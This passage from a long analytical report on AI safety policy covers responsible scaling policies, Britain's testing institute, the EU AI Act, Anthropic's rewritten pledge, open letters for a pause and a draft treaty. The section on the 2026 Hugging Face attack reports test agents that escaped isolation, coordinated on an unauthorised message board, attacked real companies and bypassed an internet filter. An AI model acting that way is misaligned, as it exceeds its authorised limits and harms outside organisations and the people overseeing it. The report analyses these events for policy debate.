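Raji told Politico that the network's concern with speculative harms was "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". AI systems already showed bias, spread false information and threatened privacy and copyright, and she expected talk of extinction to produce the wrong laws. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the focus on cataclysm "speculative science fiction". He also argued that Congress focuses on technology so rarely that its members may get only one chance to legislate, and that whoever has their attention then will decide what the law is about.

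RAND's spokesman replied that analysts can study catastrophic risks and other effects of AI at the same time. That is true of analysts, but it does not fully answer a point about Congress. Ian Bremmer, who runs the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, told VentureBeat why it may be hard to attend to both concerns. Once people treat the end of the world as a realistic possibility, he said, "every other kind of risk pales into insignificance". People who weigh a risk by multiplying its probability by the number of future lives at stake will find it hard to spend time on problems such as biased hiring software.

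Mark Beall, who had led AI policy at the Defense Department, rejected the idea that effective altruists had duped anyone. He said Pentagon officials had been working on AI risks long before the movement reached Washington. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, continued to work there after publicly calling the debate between effective altruists and their accelerationist opponents a distraction from the real problems of the day.

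Government action since then gives the objection only limited support. Biden's order dealt with discrimination, privacy and workers' rights as well as very large models. Congress did not require licenses for frontier AI, but in 2025 it addressed a harm people already suffer by passing the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI. Venkatasubramanian could still answer that Congress might have passed a privacy or discrimination law if the hearings of 2023 had spent less time on extinction. That claim cannot be tested, but disagreements between the parties had blocked a federal privacy law for years before ChatGPT, and they probably explain more of the failure than the Horizon fellows do.

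### The culture behind the advice

Shazeda Ahmed and co-authors examined a slower kind of influence in a study cited by Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*. They looked at four activities that sustain the field: web forums and careers advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They found that effective altruists, longtermists and people who study existential risk had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. The activities reinforce one another. A student may read *Superintelligence* in a campus club, take careers advice from the same circle, and later work at an AI company or in a government office with assumptions that nobody outside the circle has tested.

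This account of how ideas travel fits the careers of many people in Washington, but it analyzes only a few chosen sites and has no comparison group. Economists and arms control specialists also train their students, read each other's papers and find each other jobs. Showing that the AI safety community is unusually closed would require measuring those fields as well.

Campos and Schiff worked from published literature and did no interviews or surveys of their own. They describe a movement that is led by an elite, depends on a few rich donors, and has unusually friendly social ties to the industry it wants to restrain. They think these ties may discourage the community's main organisations from funding anything too hostile to AI companies. The community has also failed to form an alliance with AI ethics researchers, who share many of its concerns about privacy, manipulation and independent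 audits, partly because of resentment. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, some ethicists asked why he had not spoken up when the company forced out their colleague Timnit Gebru over a critical paper.

The same chapter contains evidence of disagreement within the community. Members still argue about Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Some believe it helped speed up the technology they fear. Others reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant at least bought some say over safety. The disagreement is hard to settle because it depends on what would have happened without the grant.

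Transformer reports that funders, researchers and company staff around San Francisco often share offices and homes and have relationships with one another. Its sources said that people generally handle the resulting conflicts in good faith, but the outlet warns that people in such a bubble can mistake groupthink for truth. Campos and Schiff suggest a broader movement as a remedy. They point to Henry Spira, an American campaigner for animals, who negotiated with companies such as Revlon while running advertisements and demonstrations against them, and won concessions with very little money. Policy fellows and think tanks can brief senators, but they lack a protest movement that could put pressure on lawmakers.

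## Company safety policies, the Bletchley summit and the European Union's AI Act

Congress did not adopt licensing, but in 2023 the leading AI companies began to write their own safety rules. Most of these rules use if-then commitments, in which a developer promises what it will do if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous capability. People from the two communities designed these commitments as a first step towards regulation. The approach spread from one company's policy to the European Union's rules on AI, and by 2026 companies were finding out how much they could lose by keeping such promises.

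### How the commitment works

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, describes the general form of these commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay release or further development until they are. Anthropic's rule on chemical and biological weapons is an example.

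1. The dangerous capability is significant help to people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make and use a weapon that could cause a catastrophe.
2. Anthropic tests its models for signs of this capability.
3. If a model has the capability, Anthropic must apply a set of safeguards called "AI Safety Level 3", or ASL-3. Some of them stop users from getting dangerous help, mainly through separate programs that screen questions and answers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone who steals the weights can undo the model's training to refuse.
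4. Until February 2026, Anthropic also promised not to train or release such a model without adequate safeguards.

Testing is the hardest part. Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment in which people with no relevant expertise try to make a weapon with the model's help, given perhaps $50,000 and six months. The model would count as dangerous if they had, say, more than a 10% chance of success. Nobody can run this experiment, because a successful participant would have made a weapon. Volunteers could do similar laboratory work with a harmless organism, but that is slow and expensive, so most tests consist of questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on them is unlikely to be much use as an adviser, but the developer learns much less from a good result, because answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of practical work.

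Models also improve between tests, so a developer needs a margin of safety. Anthropic's first policy called for new tests whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, and aimed for tests that would be triggered at a sixth of the dangerous level. A model that barely passed could then reach at most 4/6, or two-thirds, of the dangerous level before the next test. Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to determine what the margin should be.

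The commitment had its first real test in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the ASL-3 safeguards. The company was not sure that the model had crossed the threshold, but applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out.

### Who invented it

The idea of a "responsible scaling policy" came from ARC Evals, a small team that tested models for dangerous capabilities. It was part of the Alignment Research Center, founded by Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. Anthropic published the first such policy on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. A week later the team, which became an independent non-profit called METR that December, published its own account, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). The account credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with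 help on the framing.

METR wanted each policy to state which capabilities would be too dangerous to handle with present safeguards, and how the developer would detect them in time. The developer also had to be ready to pause, and to let outsiders check that it was following its policy. METR meant the proposal to appeal both to people who wanted to stop AI development and to people who thought it too early to worry. If the dangers were real, the tests would reveal them and development would halt. If not, the companies would lose little more than the cost of testing.

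Many of the people who most feared AI were unconvinced by responsible scaling policies. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* objected to the word "responsible" and suggested "Conditional Pause Commitments" as a more honest name. It also quoted Oliver Habryka, who complained that people were confusing an ideal policy with the one Anthropic had written. *RSPs are pauses done right* defended the policies as concrete and ready for companies to adopt immediately, and argued that campaigners for a general pause had no coherent policy. On 26 October 2023, after complaints from readers, METR amended its page to clarify that it did not intend these policies as a substitute for regulation.

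OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months. OpenAI's first version graded models from "low" to "critical" risk in areas such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI could release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or below, and could develop one further only if that risk was "high" or below. Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capabilities, but the company would choose the safeguards case by case.

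### Britain builds a testing institute

A company that tests its own models has a stake in the results. Britain was the first country to set up a government team to test AI models, starting in April 2023 with £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. Its chair was Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* titled "We must slow down the race to God-like AI".

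The taskforce drew heavily on the two communities. ARC Evals was one of its first partners, and Christiano sat on its advisory board with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who had become worried that AI could cause human extinction. Jade Leung joined the staff after helping to build the governance team at the Future of Humanity Institute and then working at OpenAI, and she later became chief technology officer. The taskforce also recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on algorithmic bias, to work on AI's effects on society.

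Prime Minister Rishi Sunak then held an international summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Before the summit, the government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies. The programme included "responsible capability scaling", weeks after Anthropic had published the first such policy. On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Sunak announced that the taskforce would become a permanent AI Safety Institute, but said Britain would not rush to regulate.

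Britain's AI Safety Institute had no legal right to examine a model. Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading companies had still not given it access to their models before release. Later that year, it tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI with its American counterpart. But a company could still decide when to give the institute access to a model and how much access to give, and could release the model whatever the testers found.

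At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made the if-then commitment in writing. Each promised to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable, to explain how it would stay below them, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not. They had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish the details. The signatories included Chinese and Middle Eastern companies, which British or American law could not easily have reached. But each company chose its own thresholds, and the agreement had no penalty for missing the deadline. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts only 12 companies with such a framework by early 2026, so at least four of the 16 had not kept their promise to produce one.

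### British objections

Just before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group, wrote to Sunak calling it a missed opportunity. They complained that large technology companies dominated the guest list while the workers and communities most affected by AI had no say. Employers were already using algorithms to help dismiss people, and banks were using them to help refuse loans. The signatories argued that a summit about future models did nothing for those people.

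This objection has more force in Britain than in Washington, because the British government set the agenda and guest list and chose to focus on frontier models. The argument for this focus was that equality, employment and data protection law already covered many of the harms in the letter, at least on paper, while nobody was checking whether a new model could help make a weapon. That is a good reason to set up an institute for testing models, but not to leave the people affected by AI out of the discussion.

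In February 2025 the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and shifted its focus towards crime and national security. Ministers said it would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, criticised the change. The new name dropped "safety", a term the communities used, but the institute continued to study how people might lose control of AI.

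By November 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute had about eight times the annual budget of its American counterpart, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). On 30 November it published a letter from its directors to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The directors warned that present safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in the Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

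Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI and called for an international agreement. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the journalist Tom Ough, who thought it had taken the letter and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham "truly exercised". The Budget had set aside another £500 million for testing models and for defences against cyberattacks. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the most powerful models, but the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes Burnham asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with evaluation. Three years after Bletchley, Britain had some of the best testers in the world, but they still depended on the goodwill of the companies whose models they tested.

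### The European Union makes it law

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021. The draft sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for risky ones such as software that screens job applicants, but it did not cover general-purpose models that anyone could adapt to thousands of uses. The Future of Life Institute, Max Tegmark's organisation, began lobbying that year to have them included. It argued that if the law covered only specific uses, the small firms that adapted a model would carry the legal burden, while the large company that built and best understood it would escape. Most of the institute's money came from Vitalik Buterin, who gave it cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021.

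EU governments were already discussing general-purpose AI in 2022, before ChatGPT made the gap in the draft AI Act obvious. The Future of Life Institute also had unlikely allies in the AI Now Institute, Timnit Gebru and other critics of the industry, who had little patience with talk of extinction. In April 2023 they urged the EU to cover general-purpose models because of the harm those models were already doing. OpenAI, however, had told officials that its general-purpose models were not inherently high-risk. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed to let developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany did not want to burden their promising AI companies, Mistral and Aleph Alpha. The Future of Life Institute campaigned against the proposal, and negotiators agreed on binding rules that December.

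ChatGPT and the European Parliament both influenced the result more than the institute did, but the institute had been making a specific argument for two years when politicians began to look for one.

The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models applied a year later. Every developer must document its model and publish a summary of the training data. A developer whose model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes above a set amount of training compute, must also:

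- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce risks on a European scale;
- report serious incidents to the authorities;
- protect the model and its hardware against attack.

These duties are broad, and the details are in a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it, among them Bengio and Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, formerly a team at the Future of Humanity Institute. Its safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company must decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept, measure the model against that level, and hold it back or withdraw it if the risk is too high. These are if-then commitments, but a regulator now reviews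 the company's documents. The code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey the Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, so it has to show by other means that it complies with the Act.

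Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If it expected to lose more than that to a rival by waiting, a fine alone would not make it wait. The Commission's power to restrict a model or take it off the European market is a much stronger threat.

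The law still lets companies propose their own acceptable levels of risk, and officials who think a level is too lax need the expertise to explain why. The duties also depend on a company putting a model on the European market, so a model kept for internal research may never be covered. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 involved models that were still in testing.

### Anthropic rewrites its promise

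Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". On 24 February 2026 the company replaced it with version 3.0, which omits that pledge. Karnofsky, who had helped develop the idea in 2023, led the rewrite.

Anthropic had already loosened the policy several times. In 2024 it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stricter safeguards, although this had been one of METR's two main examples. In May 2025, about a week before it had to meet the ASL-3 security standard, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves the standard covered. The company had reasons for both changes, arguing for example that a few disloyal employees would add little to the danger from biological weapons, which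 came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. But the second change also made the ASL-3 deadline easier to meet, and no outsider had to approve it.

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for version 3.0. The tests had turned out to be ambiguous, because its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which meant it could no longer argue that the risk was low but did not prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still unclear, and more powerful models had come out by the time such a study ended. The company had hoped that governments and rivals would act when a model crossed a threshold, but hardly any were persuaded when the crossing was uncertain.

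One company also could not implement the later safeguards alone. The RAND Corporation judged that security able to withstand the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Meanwhile, Washington had turned against regulation. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. According to Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

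The new policy separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep the ASL-3 safeguards whatever its rivals do. It promises to delay a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. It does not promise to wait in the more likely case, where several companies are close together and at least one is careless.

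In place of the pledge, Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals that it does not treat as binding. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company, by its own judgment, met one of these goals almost three months early. The goal was an automated way to find holes in its safeguards against biological weapons.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), and some concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. The defence is that the pledge had always been conditional. The first policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe, and the second widened this to any competitor about to pass a threshold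 without equivalent safeguards. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* answers that the company's staff had never talked about the policy that way, and that the document read as unconditional. Williams and Freund find that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and did not correct it.

They nevertheless came to see the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and thought it better for a company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not honour. The old rule also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force it to stop. Their best criticism is that if the problem is collective action, then by Anthropic's own logic it should push much harder for regulation.

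The ambiguity of the tests is a problem for the whole idea. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* asks what a careful person would have written in 2020, and suggests a commitment to pause if AI ever showed signs of deceiving people or faking its values. Models have since done these things, or come close, and development has continued. When a capability arrives gradually, people have time to get used to it and find reasons to think the old threshold was wrong. Sometimes the reasons are good, which makes it harder to tell whether people are correcting a mistake or abandoning a commitment.

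### The attack on Hugging Face

From 11 to 13 July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) when some of them broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

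METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test would score them. Nobody had asked them to attack a real company. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, and by the end of November Google and Meta had also reported models exceeding their limits in testing, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d'IA*.

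These incidents exposed a weakness in the if-then commitment, which relies on testing itself being safe. Developers usually test a model to find out what it can do and then add safeguards, but at Hugging Face the damage happened during the test.

OpenAI responded by delaying training. On 18 August, Axios reported that the company had paused part of its training for two weeks, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that its largest planned training run did not start until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, "critical" for cyber capabilities, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with restrictions on advanced hacking requests. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to stop developing any model whose risk was still critical after safeguards. It had since revised that framework, and could argue that the restrictions reduced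 the remaining risk, but OpenAI itself decided how well they worked.

On 20 September an agent in another training run bypassed a filter meant to keep it off the internet and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and, within days, paused all other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked this second pause to earlier cases in which agents had probed American government websites. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

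The decision on GPT-6.1 looks most like an if-then commitment, because the company gave up a release after a test found a problem. The two pauses came after something had already gone wrong, and the first followed a publicly known attack on another company. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have stopped if Hugging Face had noticed nothing.

Anthropic paused too, nine months after it dropped its pledge. On 30 November 2026 it suspended the general release of new advanced models and moved the start of its next training run from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to help develop the next one. Anthropic said no incident had forced the decision. It had listed its shares only 11 days earlier, so its managers answered to new investors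 when they accepted these delays. The pause is evidence that a company can restrain itself without a formal trigger, but Anthropic was also free not to pause.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company to oversee safety. NDTV Profit reports that it has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding".

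The accord was signed by Meta, which had refused to sign the European code, and xAI, which had signed only one chapter of it. But Meta had also signed the Seoul commitments, so its signature on another voluntary document is weak evidence that its attitude has changed. Outside audits would improve on self-assessment if auditors have a clear standard and can publish what they find, but they add little if a company can change the standard or dismiss an auditor who criticises it.

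### Speed against competition

The best argument for voluntary rules is that companies can adopt them quickly and learn from the results. The European Union took more than five years after proposing its AI Act to gain the power to punish developers of general-purpose models, while three leading companies had if-then policies within about eight months of the first one. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, argues that safety measures should develop as products do, through early release and repeated improvement. If legislators had written the tests into law in 2023, companies might still be running tests that nearly every new model passes.

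Voluntary policies have also changed what companies do. Anthropic says it built better filters against chemical and biological weapons because its policy required them, and that some rivals then built similar ones. The European code and state laws in California and New York borrowed the idea of a published safety framework from company policies. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls this a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks people who choose a job at Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

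In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that a company has to build ever more powerful models to lead such a race, which pushes its rivals to do the same. He thinks the standard they are racing towards is still far too low. The filters were also fairly cheap, and Anthropic describes their cost as reasonable. Its practice held up well while safeguards were affordable, but it withdrew the promise to pause before reaching a threshold at which keeping that promise would have been costly.

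Competition discourages any one company from stopping on its own. If five similar companies each create an equal share of the danger, one that stops bears the whole cost of stopping and removes at most a fifth of the danger, or less if its customers and researchers go to the other four. METR anticipated this in 2023, when it suggested that if-then commitments include an escape clause for a company whose rivals would not slow down. It asked that any company using the clause say openly that its work was no longer safe. In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself a similar right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. These clauses are reasonable for each company, but if every company has one, a single careless developer can free all the others from their commitments.

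In the Carnegie Endowment essay, Karnofsky wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He hoped governments could begin turning the tested parts of those commitments into law after about two years, in the autumn of 2026. By then Europe had done so for models on its market. The United States had an accord it could not enforce, and the head of Anthropic was asking for a law that would require outside testing and cover models that companies use only internally.

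## Calls for a pause and for an international treaty

Under an if-then commitment, a company keeps building until a test finds something dangerous. Some people in the two communities wanted developers to stop earlier. Because a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, these people asked for a pause that would bind everyone, first in open letters and later in a draft treaty between states.

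### Four appeals

The Future of Life Institute published the first letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a "public and verifiable" pause of at least six months, during which no AI laboratory would train systems "more powerful than GPT-4". According to Fortune (2023), the letter also asked for new regulators, liability rules and public money for safety research. In its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute explained that it did not want to stop all AI research or take existing products off the market.

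The letter has 31,810 signatures, including Elon Musk's. No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started an AI company that same year. Nobody could have checked compliance, because the letter did not say how to measure a system's power. A pause may not have required much change at OpenAI, since Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time.

The second appeal, on 30 May 2023, was a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. It called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the appeal, notes that Meta's executives did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, argued in the *AI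 Extinction Statement Press Release* that countries had cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war and should make the same effort on AI.

The Los Angeles Times headline *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. That suspicion is reasonable for the executives, since calling their product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. It doesn't explain why Hinton, who had just left Google, or Bengio, a university professor, signed. But the one-sentence warning didn't commit its signatories to any action, which probably helped it attract so many company leaders.

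In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* (22 October 2025), the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Hinton, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, among the signatories. The Future of Life Institute counted more than 15,000 signatures on the first day.

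In the fourth appeal, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outpace anyone's ability to control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing frontier AI development. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic signed, and by the next day there were more than 1,200 signatories, according to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company, as Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

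The employees asked for the ability to slow down because every company and country is under pressure not to do so first. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down, which made the statement much easier for insiders to sign than a ban. The statement also addressed a practical problem that earlier appeals had mostly overlooked. A government that agreed to a pause in 2023 would have had no way of knowing whether others were keeping to it.

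### The argument for stopping altogether

Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the March 2023 letter because he thought it asked for too little. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt in *Time* that month, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. His institute, MIRI, announced in January 2024 that it would concentrate on persuading governments to halt work on AI smarter than humans. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, set out their full case for a halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

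1. Nobody writes the goals of a modern AI system. An automated process adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and no one can read its goals from those numbers.
2. Many different goals would lead to good performance in training, so the system will probably end up with goals that its makers did not choose. Natural selection "trained" humans to pass on their genes, yet people invented contraception.
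3. A system much smarter than people would be able to pursue its goals against their wishes. It would not have to hate them to kill them. It might want the resources they live on, or want to stop them from building a rival.
4. Engineers usually learn from failure, but nobody would survive this one to learn from it.

The argument depends mostly on the second step, which is open to dispute. No one could test early humans and correct them as they evolved, whereas developers can test a model, find a fault and train it again. Models trained this way mostly do what people ask. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a weak, supervised model can behave well without having the right goals, and that the correction has to work on a system able to resist it. Evidence from present models can't settle the question, which is a good reason to doubt the certainty of the book's title.

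The case for a halt doesn't require that certainty, however. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), from MIRI's technical governance team, wrote the most detailed plan for a halt, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They base their case on a 10% chance of extinction and point out that nuclear regulators act on risks hundreds of times less likely.

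### What the draft treaty would require

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, a developer in a third country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The agreement therefore has to cover the whole world. The United States and China would lead it as the first members of an executive council, and would draw in other countries with security guarantees and access to computing, or with sanctions if necessary.

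The draft would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and could do smaller ones freely. The 10^24 limit is a tenth of the European Union's threshold for systemic risk. Training Llama 3.1 took about 38 times the draft's limit, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones with as many operations as these two.

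To enforce this, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. They would use sales records, electricity consumption, inspections, whistleblowers and their intelligence services, and would track new chips from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored building. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones.

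Scher and colleagues do not derive the limit of 16 chips, but the arithmetic supports it. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 of them do 6.4 × 10^15. To reach the ban they would have to run for

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 × 10^8 seconds,

or about five years. The same chips would pass the lower threshold in only 18 days, so a small laboratory could easily carry out runs that needed approval without asking for it.

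The treaty would also forbid research that makes general AI more capable, but not work on narrow uses such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden research, so officials could check on them through interviews and whistleblowers. The restrictions would last until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years and broadly agreed that their methods worked, which could take decades. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not want to sign the full agreement now, so their plan builds up to it in smaller steps.

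### Cheating, better algorithms and force

A state can cheat openly or in secret. Cheating in secret takes only a small share of the world's chips, and Scher and colleagues recognise that the danger depends on the absolute number of chips that inspectors miss. A state that hid 10,000 H100s, out of the millions that Nvidia has sold, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten months. Those chips would draw perhaps 15 megawatts, as much as a large factory, so a spy agency might or might not notice them.

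Open defection is harder to prevent. The treaty leaves monitored data centres standing, so a government that expelled the inspectors would already have the hardware it needed to resume AI development. North Korea, which had to make plutonium first, tested a nuclear bomb in 2006, three years after announcing its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Scher and colleagues say that if countries dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because it would also take away the AI that people use today. Keeping the hardware makes the treaty easier to sign, but it also lets a defector resume development sooner.

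Better algorithms threaten the treaty even if everyone obeys the limits on training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a legal training run of 10^24 operations would in five years produce a model as capable as one that takes about 2.4 × 10^26 operations today. To keep capability constant, the limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall at the same rate, from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years. After that, inspectors would have to start monitoring ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

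The treaty therefore depends on the research ban, which is much harder to verify than the limits on chips. A researcher can work out an idea on paper, and a single discovery can equal years of ordinary progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven. Even a ban that worked well would allow some progress over the decades they have in mind. If secret or accidental advances cut the number of operations needed by only a sixth each year, that number would still fall about 38-fold in 20 years.

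Critics fear that such powers would lead to authoritarian government. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the powers to track researchers and centralise computing, but argue that the present course is worse because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. The surveillance would also be far narrower than Bostrom's freedom tags, which would cover everyone on Earth, but only as long as dangerous AI needs thousands of chips and rare skills.

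If sanctions fail, the draft treaty lets countries "disrupt, slow, or impede" a forbidden project by other means at their disposal, which could include sabotage or an attack. This might work against a weak state, though people could be killed. Enforcement would be weakest against the United States and China, the two countries most able to break the treaty. Neither can credibly threaten the other in this way, because each has nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike.

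Attackers can also be wrong about their target. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist, and a data centre is more ambiguous than a weapons plant because the same chips can be used to train a forbidden model or to run one that answers customers' questions. Using force makes sense only to a government that is confident that the project will soon produce a superintelligence and that people will lose control of it. Members of the two communities disagree about both points, and a treaty would not make them clearer.

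### Reformers and abolitionists

Many people who worked on AI policy shared the fear but opposed a public campaign for a pause. In his October 2023 essay "We're Not Ready", Holden Karnofsky wrote that the world would pause AI development if it were up to him, but he was less sure whether a partial pause would help.

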